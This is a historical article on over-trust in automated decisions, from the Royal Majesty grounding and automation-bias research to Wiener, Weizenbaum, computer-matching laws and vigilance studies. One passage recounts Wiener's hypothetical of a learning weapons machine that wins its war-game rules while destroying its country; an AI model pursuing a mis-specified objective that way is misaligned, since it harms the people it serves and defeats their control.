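# Warnings about over-trusting automated decisions, from the first computers to modern AI

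## What over-trust in automation is and how it is measured

Over-trust in automation means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, whether the machine monitors, advises or decides. Psychologists, engineers, lawyers and official inquiries have warned about it since the 1940s. One well-documented case is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* off Massachusetts on 10 June 1995. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna worked loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch. The autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted off course.

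The officers on the bridge had several chances to notice that the ship was off course, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1997) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and took it for the one he expected, because he thought the position on the central display made a check unnecessary. It was probably a different buoy that marked a shoal well to the west. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts then reported unfamiliar lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The ship ran aground about 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB found that the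 probable causes included the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on what he had heard.

### The terms

Automation is the use of a machine to sense, judge or act where a person otherwise would. A decision aid is a system that gives recommendations to a person who formally decides, such as software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about a person, such as whether a benefit claimant owes money back.

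The software may use fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model. Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as stopping a payment once declared income passes a limit. A statistical score uses patterns in past records to estimate how likely something is, such as whether two photographs show the same face. A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, and its false answers can be as well written as its true ones. The difference matters to whoever checks the output, because a faulty rule goes wrong in the same way every time it applies, while a language model's mistakes often follow no pattern that a user could learn.

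Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists gave it that name in the second half of the 1990s. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish the two kinds of error in which it most often appears. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. Officers on the *Royal Majesty* made both. For hours none of them noticed that the receiver had lost its signal, which was an omission error. The second officer made a commission error by holding course despite the missing buoy and the strange lights, which were evidence that the display was wrong.

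Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. An operator who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be dividing her attention sensibly, so judging her complacent requires knowing how often the system fails and what else she had to watch. Papers differ on how to separate complacency from automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, uses "automation bias" for the response to wrong advice and "complacency" for the response to missing advice, so omission errors do not count as automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) instead counts both omission and commission errors as results of automation bias. It also found that researchers had mostly studied bias and complacency separately, although both depend on where a person's attention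 goes. It is disputed whether complacency causes accidents or is only a name that investigators attach to them afterwards.

People can also trust a machine too little. In a 1997 paper that set much of the vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation when one should not, and "disuse" for ignoring it when one should rely on it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are frequent when designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. As an invented example, suppose an alarm catches every real fault and sounds wrongly in 1% of the checks where there is no fault. If a fault is present once in 1,000 checks, then 10,000 checks produce 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the real faults. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for designers and managers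 automating a function without regard to how it affects the people who still work alongside it. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so an operator's over-trust may begin with a design or management decision made long before the operator started the job.

Calibrated trust lies between misuse and disuse, and matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Specifying the task matters because a system can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. Trust is an attitude, but researchers mostly observe behaviour, so many prefer the term "appropriate reliance". The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that the term's definition differs from paper to paper, and that even the standard work on trust in automation, by Lee and See, gave examples of inappropriate reliance without defining appropriate reliance.

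### Why agreement proves little

When a person and a machine give the same answer, the person may have deferred to the machine or may have worked out the answer independently. A high rate of agreement can therefore result from blind acceptance or from a competent reviewer working with a good machine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that if someone's first answer already matched the AI's, no one can infer reliance from the final answer.

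Experimenters get round this by asking twice. The participant answers alone, sees the machine's advice, and then answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that build on the two answers. One is the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the machine's. The other, the weight of advice, suits numerical estimates:

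weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (machine's answer − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of one means the person adopted it entirely.

Neither figure separates good reliance from bad, since moving three-quarters of the way towards the machine's answer is wise when the machine is right. To separate them, the experimenter has to know the true answer and sort the cases by it. Over-reliance is then giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong first answer against correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, reports both. Teams missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to help them, and switched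 to a wrong answer on its advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not show which error was more common. They also vary a good deal with the situation. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance on the correct advice rose to 64.5%. The label "under-reliance" is a little odd here, because those teams were trusting the AI that was wrong.

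Asking people for their answer both before and after they see the machine's output makes them form their own view first, and automation bias is largely a failure to do so. A second officer who had to plot his position by hand before looking at the display would have been in much less danger. Rates from such experiments may therefore understate over-trust in jobs where people see the machine's answer first.

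Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term whenever a user accepts incorrect advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses it only when a person trusts the machine where it does worse than the person would unaided. Suppose a clerk is right 80% of the time, has an aid that is right 95% of the time, and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. She will make the fewest mistakes by accepting every answer, yet under the first definition she over-relies in one case out of twenty. The second definition fits her case better, and it is the one an organisation needs when deciding whether to use the aid.

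In real incidents, we rarely know how people would have acted on the same information from a human source. Sottile (2026) reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail after a face-recognition system linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. The Fargo police have acknowledged errors and called their reliance on the system part of the issue. They also say investigators took further steps independent of AI, but it is unclear what those steps turned up. Over-trust is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the case can say what the detectives would have done with the same lead from a human witness.

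A decision linked to an AI tool's error is not always a case of automation bias. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary for England and Wales, examined a West Midlands Police report about the risk posed by visiting football supporters. The report cited a match that never took place, and one interviewee said the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The invented match cannot explain the local safety group's advice to give the visitors no tickets, because the report was dated 24 October 2025, eight days after the group gave that advice. Cooke found that the force had shown confirmation bias in handling the matter, readily accepting whatever fitted what officers already believed. Several of the report's other inaccuracies overstated what Dutch police and official Dutch reports had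 said, with no sign that a machine was involved.

The *Royal Majesty* is a stronger case because the NTSB could identify ordinary watchkeeping that would have worked better than what the officers did with the automation. The officer could have checked the ship's second position system, Loran-C, which he knew was accurate in those waters. Setting the radar to a longer range would have shown him Nantucket Island.

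### When human review adds errors

The useful test is whether a person and a machine together do worse than an alternative that was actually available, usually the person alone or the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured all three. Measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g), people with an AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) and somewhat worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

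In two tasks from a single set of experiments, with the same interface and participant pool, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only in the task where people were better than the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine, but they did not test this. They also caution that the results varied widely and that laboratory tasks may not resemble how organisations use AI.

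These figures do not prove over-trust. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision and could have accepted the machine's answer. A pair can then score below the machine alone only if the person overturns more right answers than wrong ones, so the four points lost on hotel reviews are the net effect of people rejecting good advice. Over-trust shows up when the pair is compared with the person alone, because the pair scores lower if people give up more correct answers than they gain by following the machine. On average, the pairs in these experiments scored higher than people alone, though an average can hide bad results on the few occasions when the machine fails.

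In a hypothetical example, an automated aid handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every output and corrects 60% of the errors, but also overrides 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Aid was right (950 cases) | Aid was wrong (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 902.5 correct | 20 errors |
| Reviewer overrides | 47.5 errors | 30 correct |

Review raises the number of errors from 50 to 67.5. The reviewer catches most of the machine's mistakes, missing 20, but introduces 47.5 new errors by changing correct outputs. The total rises because correct outputs are nineteen times as common as wrong ones.

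Let *e* be the aid's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per case and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It breaks even when these are equal:

*f* = *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*) = 0.6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.032

So this reviewer helps only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 3.2% of the correct outputs, or 30 in 950. This limit falls as the aid improves. If the aid erred in 10 cases out of 1,000 and she still caught 60% of its errors, the limit would be about 0.6%. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may raise *c*, but it is also likely to raise *f*, which applies to far more cases.

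The sum treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. If letting a machine error through does *k* times as much harm as wrongly overriding a correct output, review prevents 30*k* units of harm and causes 47.5, so it is worth having once *k* exceeds about 1.6. The ratio is very probably higher than that when the machine error is a missed tumour and the wrong override leads to an unnecessary second scan.

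The choice of comparison matters just as much. If the reviewer would have got 100 cases wrong working alone, 67.5 errors is an improvement, though still worse than the machine alone. Where law or ethics forbids leaving the decision to the machine, her unaided work is the fair comparison. The total also doesn't show whether she trusts the aid too much or too little. The 20 errors she lets through may be over-trust, but the other 47.5, which make her result worse than the machine's, come from trusting the aid too little.

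Two lines of research on these problems developed with little contact between them. Psychologists and engineers studied operators such as pilots and plant controllers, who watch a machine from minute to minute and may be hurt themselves if it fails. Lawyers, scholars of government and official inquiries studied public administration, where a system's output becomes a debt notice or a refusal and the harm falls on someone other than the official who accepted it. Over-trust is easier to measure in a simulator, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can count both missed errors and wrong overrides. A benefits office often has no record of the right answer, so a wrong decision that nobody appeals looks the same in the files as a right one.

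## Early warnings about computer judgement and the first laws, 1960–1990

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that careful watching might not prevent a machine's failures, because even if people could eventually understand everything it did, they might understand it too late. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was responding to a common belief that people could always step in and change a machine's course, since nothing could come out of it that its makers had not put in.

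Wiener argued mainly that a machine works faster than the people in charge of it, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, just as a driver may brake too late to avoid hitting a wall. People also need information before they can correct anything. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a switch within reach but no way of knowing when to use it.

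Wiener cited a checkers program developed at IBM as evidence that machines could surpass their makers. The program adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board, such as the number of pieces, based on which weights had accompanied wins in past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy at finishing games from a winning position. Wiener concluded that this kind of programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its results.

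Norbert Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of launching weapons. No one could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

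One of his examples fits the argument badly. He described a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. Six months is ample time to react, but the owner had no habit of checking the warehouse. His failure is closer to complacency than to being unable to keep up with the machine.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, and said that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down (passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, and Wiener had invited it by comparing machines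 to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. But Wiener's argument about speed does not require a machine to have a will. A programmer can specify every rule and still fail to foresee what follows from them, and those unforeseen results would be among Samuel's subsidiary intentions.

Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and describes its problems as ones people ought to delegate to machines. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called his later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears largely unjustified by events. He also complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. An operator's reliance on a machine he has not checked is also a human failing, so Samuel's complaint leaves open who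 should guard against it and how.

### Weizenbaum and the users of ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the problem of over-trusting computers by writing programs that seemed cleverer than they were. In 1962 he described one that played five-in-a-row. According to *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his work, he proposed that a programmer's score for such a program should be the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to realise it.

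Weizenbaum's best-known program, ELIZA, held typed conversations in English. It searched the user's sentence for keywords from a list, picked the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum reasoned that people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, so ELIZA could ask who in particular. The script called DOCTOR imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encourages clients to talk by repeating their own words to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can plausibly act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. In *ELIZA*, the 1966 paper that explained the program, he wrote that he wanted readers to revise their opinion of it and that few programs had ever needed this more.

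Joseph Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would stop people from believing it understood them, but it did not. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with a fairly simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called this tendency to credit computers with understanding the "Eliza effect".

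The story is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) found that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" whose conversation Weizenbaum printed, and nobody has established who either of them was. Archive copies of the conversation differ, and handwritten edits indicate that Weizenbaum tidied it before publication. The secretary's request for privacy does not show that she believed ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy for a diary. Weizenbaum saw attachment, but he did not measure over-trust, which would require people to act on ELIZA's output despite better evidence.

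Weizenbaum's second concern was programs that nobody understands. Large systems grow as one programmer after another adds to them, until no single person can explain why they produce a given result. But he held that even a huge system can be comprehensible if it models a robust theory, as a program for calculating orbits does. Ronni Rosenberg, a student at MIT, took this further in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), arguing that a system's incomprehensibility is strongly related to how far people are obliged to trust it. People who cannot understand a program can test its results from outside or refuse to use it, but if their job allows neither, they have to trust its output.

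Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) opened by mocking the standard essay on the subject, which lists the good that computers have done and then adds a few cautions. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum argued that once no human being is responsible for a computer's output, there is no question of justice left to raise and no theory to dispute. A claimant can dispute an official's reasons, but has nothing to argue against if the only reason is that the computer produced the result.

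His third point was the most radical, because it did not depend on computers making mistakes. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct, but said that computers "ought not be given such tasks" because their decisions would always rest on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept". In his view, a computer cannot grow up among people as a child does, so its intelligence remains alien to some human affairs however powerful it becomes. Evidence that a sentencing program agreed with good judges 99% of the time would not have answered his objection.

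### What AI researchers answered

Both Weizenbaum's book and many of the replies to it were bad-tempered. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, treated the book as an attack on science and objected that Weizenbaum ruled out work as immoral without weighing its harms and benefits. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that surgeons had also "cured" some mental disorders by lobotomy, and that any harm done by a cure also counts. He feared that a patient treated by a program would learn to see himself as an object. He also denied that he had set any limit on a computer's reasoning power. The two men disagreed about whether some uses are wrong even when they work, a question that testing a program's accuracy cannot settle.

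Other readers were more interested in when a person may rely on a program. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on programs that advise scientists and doctors, thought Weizenbaum's principle was too broad. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) points out that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes desirable, as when a polling station counts anonymous votes. Taken to the extreme, the principle would also require choosing the worst human decision-maker over the best program.

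Buchanan nevertheless took from the book a test of who should use such programs. By this test, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Designers can help by writing programs that show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. He asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, a question that designers of decision aids still work on. He assumed that a manager who sees the reasoning will judge it well, which no one had yet tested in 1976.

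The geneticist Joshua Lederberg proposed a different safeguard, which was to judge programs by experience. In an email to McCarthy containing his review of Weizenbaum's book (Lederberg, 1976, *Weizenbaum book*), he expected that people would solve some hard problems only with programs that had grown beyond anything a human author could write out in detail. Users could then solve a problem without understanding the solution. Lederberg wrote that the cleverness of its designers was no reason to trust such a program, since it had become another experiment, "to be validated only by experience". According to a note on the archive copy of the review (Lederberg, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*), the *New York Times Book Review* had accepted it but, as far as Lederberg knew, never printed it.

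Lederberg's standard of validation by experience can be met only if someone collects that experience, which is easier in a laboratory than in an office. A chemist who gets a wrong structure from a program will usually find out when the next experiment fails. A welfare department has no such check on decisions that nobody appeals, and it even saves money when it wrongly cuts off a claimant.

### Government files and the first legal limits

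By the early 1970s, governments were using computers to decide claims. Norway began using a computer system to handle housing benefit in 1972. Entitlement depended on facts such as income, household size and housing costs, so programmers could write most of the legal rules as arithmetic. An official no longer had to work through each file, and two households with the same figures got the same answer.

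This gain in equal treatment brought a new risk. Statutes often leave questions open to interpretation, such as who belongs to a household, and a programmer has to settle on one answer before the program will run. If he misreads the statute, the error harms everyone in the same position, and neither the claimants nor the officials may know that he made a choice. Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, described a related change in officials' work, in which policy questions turn into technical ones as an organisation adopts computers. Its staff concentrate on means and have fewer chances to use independent judgement about ends.

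In the United States the first official response concerned records. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, appointed an advisory committee under Willis Ware, a computer engineer at the RAND Corporation, and Weizenbaum was one of its members. Its report of July 1973, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, concluded that computers made it easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. The committee proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

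- No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Organisations that hold or use personal data must ensure that the data are reliable for the intended use, and guard against misuse.

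The fifth principle bears most directly on over-trust because it ties a record's reliability to its use. An address accurate enough for mailing a newsletter may be too old to prove where someone lived in the month she claimed a benefit. Congress put much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. The Act also let an agency disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting it. Agencies later relied heavily on that exception.

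France went further and regulated automated decisions themselves. In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link official files through each person's national identification number. The outcry led the government to appoint a commission, and the law on computing, files and freedoms followed on 6 January 1978. Its second article covered administrative and private decisions that involved an assessment of human behaviour. It prohibited basing them solely on automated processing of information ("pour seul fondement un traitement automatisé d'informations") that defined the person's profile or personality.

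For courts, the article left out the word "sole", so a judge could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile. The difference suggests that French legislators doubted whether a judge who had seen a profile could give it only its proper weight. They feared that a portrait assembled from files would replace a judgement about the person. The next article gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them. Weizenbaum thought computers would take away something close to this.

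An early test case was GAMIN, a system that used the health certificates doctors completed for every infant to select children for follow-up by the child-health services. A poor score computed from a form could lead officials to visit a family. In 1981 the CNIL, the data-protection authority set up by the 1978 law, gave an unfavourable opinion on the system.

The French rule had two limits. It covered profiles and assessments of behaviour, so a program like Norway's, which applied fixed rules to income and rent, would probably have fallen outside it. Outside the courts, it barred only decisions that had a profile as their "sole" basis, so an organisation could use one as long as something else, such as an official's opinion, also counted. The article did not specify how much the official had to know or do. European Union legislators included a version of the rule in the data-protection laws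 of 1995 and 2016, which left the same difficulty over what "solely" means.

### Computer matching in the United States

American agencies meanwhile began using computer matching, in which an agency compares two sets of records that different bodies collected for different purposes. This involved no profile of anyone's personality.

1. An agency obtains two files, for example a list of welfare recipients and a payroll.
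2. A program pairs the records that share an identifier, normally the Social Security number.
3. The program lists the pairs that look wrong, such as a recipient who also draws a salary or whose bank balance is higher than she declared. Officials called these pairs "hits".
4. A caseworker investigates the hit, or treats it as proof and sends a notice that payments will stop.
5. The recipient has to show that the records are mistaken or that there is an innocent explanation.

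The program detects a difference between two files, but whether it means fraud depends on facts that neither file contains. Errors can enter at every step. A clerk may have mistyped a Social Security number, or a relative may be using it. The salary may date from before the benefit began. Some low-paid employees are also entitled to welfare, so both records can be accurate and the payment lawful.

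When few recipients cheat, most of the people flagged by a match may be honest, just as most alarms for a rare fault may be false. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1% of a million recipients conceal income. A match that flags 90% of them and 2% of the honest recipients would flag 9,000 people correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so fewer than a third of those flagged would have concealed income. An office that stopped payments because of a match alone would cut off 19,800 honest people.

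Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, announced the first large federal matching exercise, Project Match, in November 1977. His department compared the federal payroll with state rolls for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families. Lawyers at the Civil Service Commission, which held personnel records, at first objected that nothing at the matching stage indicated that any of the employees had broken a law. The agencies went ahead by treating the disclosure as a routine use under the Privacy Act. Only a small fraction of the initial hits ended in prosecution, which shows that a hit was far from a proven case. Supporters could answer that deterrence and recovered payments mattered more than convictions.

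Matching spread quickly to the states. In 1982, Massachusetts compared its welfare rolls with bank accounts and sent termination notices to people whose balances seemed too high. Critics often cited the case of an elderly woman who lost her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of a deposit above the asset limit. The money was set aside for her funeral, and the rules exempted it. The computer had correctly identified the account and its balance, but the staff wrongly assumed this proved that she had money to spend. This was a commission error as described in the previous section, except that the evidence against the computer's result was in the bank's papers, which nobody had checked.

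### Shattuck, Kusserow and the Act of 1988

*Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computer professionals, published arguments for and against matching side by side in June 1984. John Shattuck, who had led the Washington office of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued against it. He wrote that investigators normally need a reason to suspect a person before they search her papers, but a match searches the records of everyone on a list to find suspects. He argued that matching also reverses the presumption of innocence, because a person who turns up as a hit has to explain herself. He added that agencies had stretched the routine-use exception until it no longer protected anyone, and that people identified by a match had no guarantee of notice or a fair chance to contest it.

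Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, defended computer matching. He regarded it as a faster form of the comparisons that auditors had always made, and said that the government owed it to taxpayers to look for waste. His department had compared Medicare's records of deaths with Social Security payments and found benefits still going to people who had died. He said that staff treated a hit only as a lead and verified it before they acted.

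Much of this dispute depends on how caseworkers treat hits in step 4. If they treat them as leads, Shattuck's worry about the presumption of innocence is much weaker, though his objection to searching everyone's records remains. If they treat them as findings, Kusserow's defence fails by its own standard. Massachusetts showed that at least some offices treated hits as findings. Congress took a mixed position that same year, requiring states to match benefit claims against wage and tax data but telling them to verify the tax data independently before reducing anyone's benefit.

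The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 made the good practice Kusserow had described a general duty for federal benefit programmes. Before running a match, the agencies involved had to sign a written agreement stating the match's purpose, legal authority and expected results, including any savings. A data integrity board inside each agency had to approve the agreement. After a match flagged someone, an agency could not suspend, reduce, end or finally deny a payment until it had independently verified the information, told the person what it had found and how to contest it, and waited for the reply period to end.

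Congress also defined verification. Where relevant, the agency had to confirm the amount of the asset or income, whether the person actually had access to it for her own use, and the period in which she had it. The second requirement covers the funeral money in Massachusetts almost exactly, and the third covers salary that someone earned before she claimed. A caseworker cannot confirm either by rechecking the match, and has to go to the bank, the employer or the claimant.

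The Act exempted several kinds of matching, including some for tax and law enforcement, and a 1990 amendment let the boards waive independent verification for a narrow class of data in which they had high confidence. The duties before a match seem to have achieved little. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Act had hardly affected the quality of the decisions to approve matches or the analysis behind them. This is not very surprising, because the boards consisted of officials from the agencies that wanted to do the matching. The duty to verify each hit depended less on the boards, because a claimant could cite it when an agency failed to verify.

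### Australia's Act of 1990

Australia adopted similar rules after its government abandoned a plan for a national identity card in 1987. The government then extended the tax file number, previously used only for tax, to people who claimed benefits. The Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990 allowed the Tax Office and benefit agencies to compare their records using that number.

The Act limited the number of matching cycles a year and set deadlines by which an agency had to act on a discrepancy or destroy the data. Before cutting a payment or recovering money because of a match, the agency had to write to the person, set out the information and the action it proposed, and allow a fixed period for her to show why it should not go ahead. Guidelines attached to the Act also required reasonable procedures for confirming that results were valid. The Privacy Commissioner, who was outside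 the agencies that stood to save money, supervised the programme. These protections were specific to this programme, and an agency that matched data another way could avoid many of them. Robodebt, the scheme that later raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of Australians, also began by comparing tax and benefit records.

### A person in the decision, or proof before harm

The French legislators guarded against a different fault from their American and Australian counterparts. Suppose an employer reports a salary under the wrong Social Security number, and a computer match attributes the income to a claimant who never earned it. Requiring an official to take part in the decision does little to protect her if he has only the same two records, since he will see the same discrepancy and may well sign. Requiring him to confirm the income with the employer will probably expose the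 mistake, even if he trusts the computer completely.

Suppose a program labels a father a risk to his children because of his age, address and record of unemployment. An official who checks these facts will find them all correct, because the fault lies in the judgement drawn from them. Someone must have both the authority and the inclination to reject that judgement. The French rule tried to keep such a person in the process. To work, it needed someone like Buchanan's competent manager, who understands a program and is willing to override it, but the law could not require the person involved to be competent.

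Verification is also easier to audit than a signature. An inspector can ask to see the letter from the bank, but cannot tell from a signature whether the official thought for an hour or for two seconds. Verification takes time and staff, and more of both as the number of hits grows, so an agency under pressure to save money has a reason to skip it. The compulsory wait before benefits stop partly answers Wiener's objection about speed, because the claimant has time to respond before the agency may act. However, the government keeps paying some people who are not entitled to the money while it checks.

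## Pilots and plant operators set to watch machines, 1948–1993

Someone watching a radar screen has minutes at most to confirm a signal, while a benefits office could take weeks to confirm a computer match. During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar scopes for the small blips that meant a German submarine. They were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

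### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's Clock Test, whose results he published in 1948, was simple. A six-inch pointer moved the same distance around a plain white clock face every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. According to *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022), the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred required a response. Some people watched for two hours, some for one, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

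People missed more skips after the first half hour. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the loss at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. A break restored performance completely. Mackworth also tried to keep people alert without a break. A telephone message after an hour, urging them to try harder, sharply improved their performance, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. He also warned them to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference.

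Observers may report fewer signals as a session goes on because their attention wears out or because they become less willing to report a doubtful signal. Researchers can separate the two by counting false reports as well as correct ones. If both fall, the observer has probably become stricter about what she reports. If only correct reports fall, she has become worse at telling real signals from false ones. The National Academies review found that observers had often become stricter, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. Their ability to distinguish real signals seemed to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

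People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are less frequent. This matters for anyone watching a dependable machine, because its failures are rare signals. People who train with frequent signals do better later, even after signals become rare.

### Dividing the work

In 1951 ten American researchers wrote a report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at quick and forceful responses, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculation, and doing many things at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011) pointed out in *Why the Fitts list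 has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers were still citing the "Fitts list" sixty years later.

The list did not include monitoring among human strengths, but designers ended up giving people that job by assigning each function to whichever performer was better, human or machine. For example, a machine would hold an aircraft at a set height, which is repetitive and needs quick corrections, while the pilot would deal with an engine fire, which needs judgement. Nobody knows when a fire will start, so once the machine had taken over the continuous work, the pilot was left to sit and watch. Mackworth had shown three years earlier that people monitor poorly.

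Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than many who used their list. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and they recognised that the need to maintain people's skills might also affect how to divide work between people and machines. In 1962 Fitts noted a further difficulty: once psychologists understand exactly how a person performs a function, engineers should in principle be able to build a machine that does the same, leaving people only the tasks that nobody could yet specify.

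Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. Their subject in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) was underwater vehicles that people steer from a distance. These six levels show the range:

- **Level 1:** the person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
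- **Level 3:** the computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
- **Level 5:** the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
- **Level 7:** the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
- **Level 10:** the computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person about it.

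A person who is not paying attention and fails to respond blocks the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

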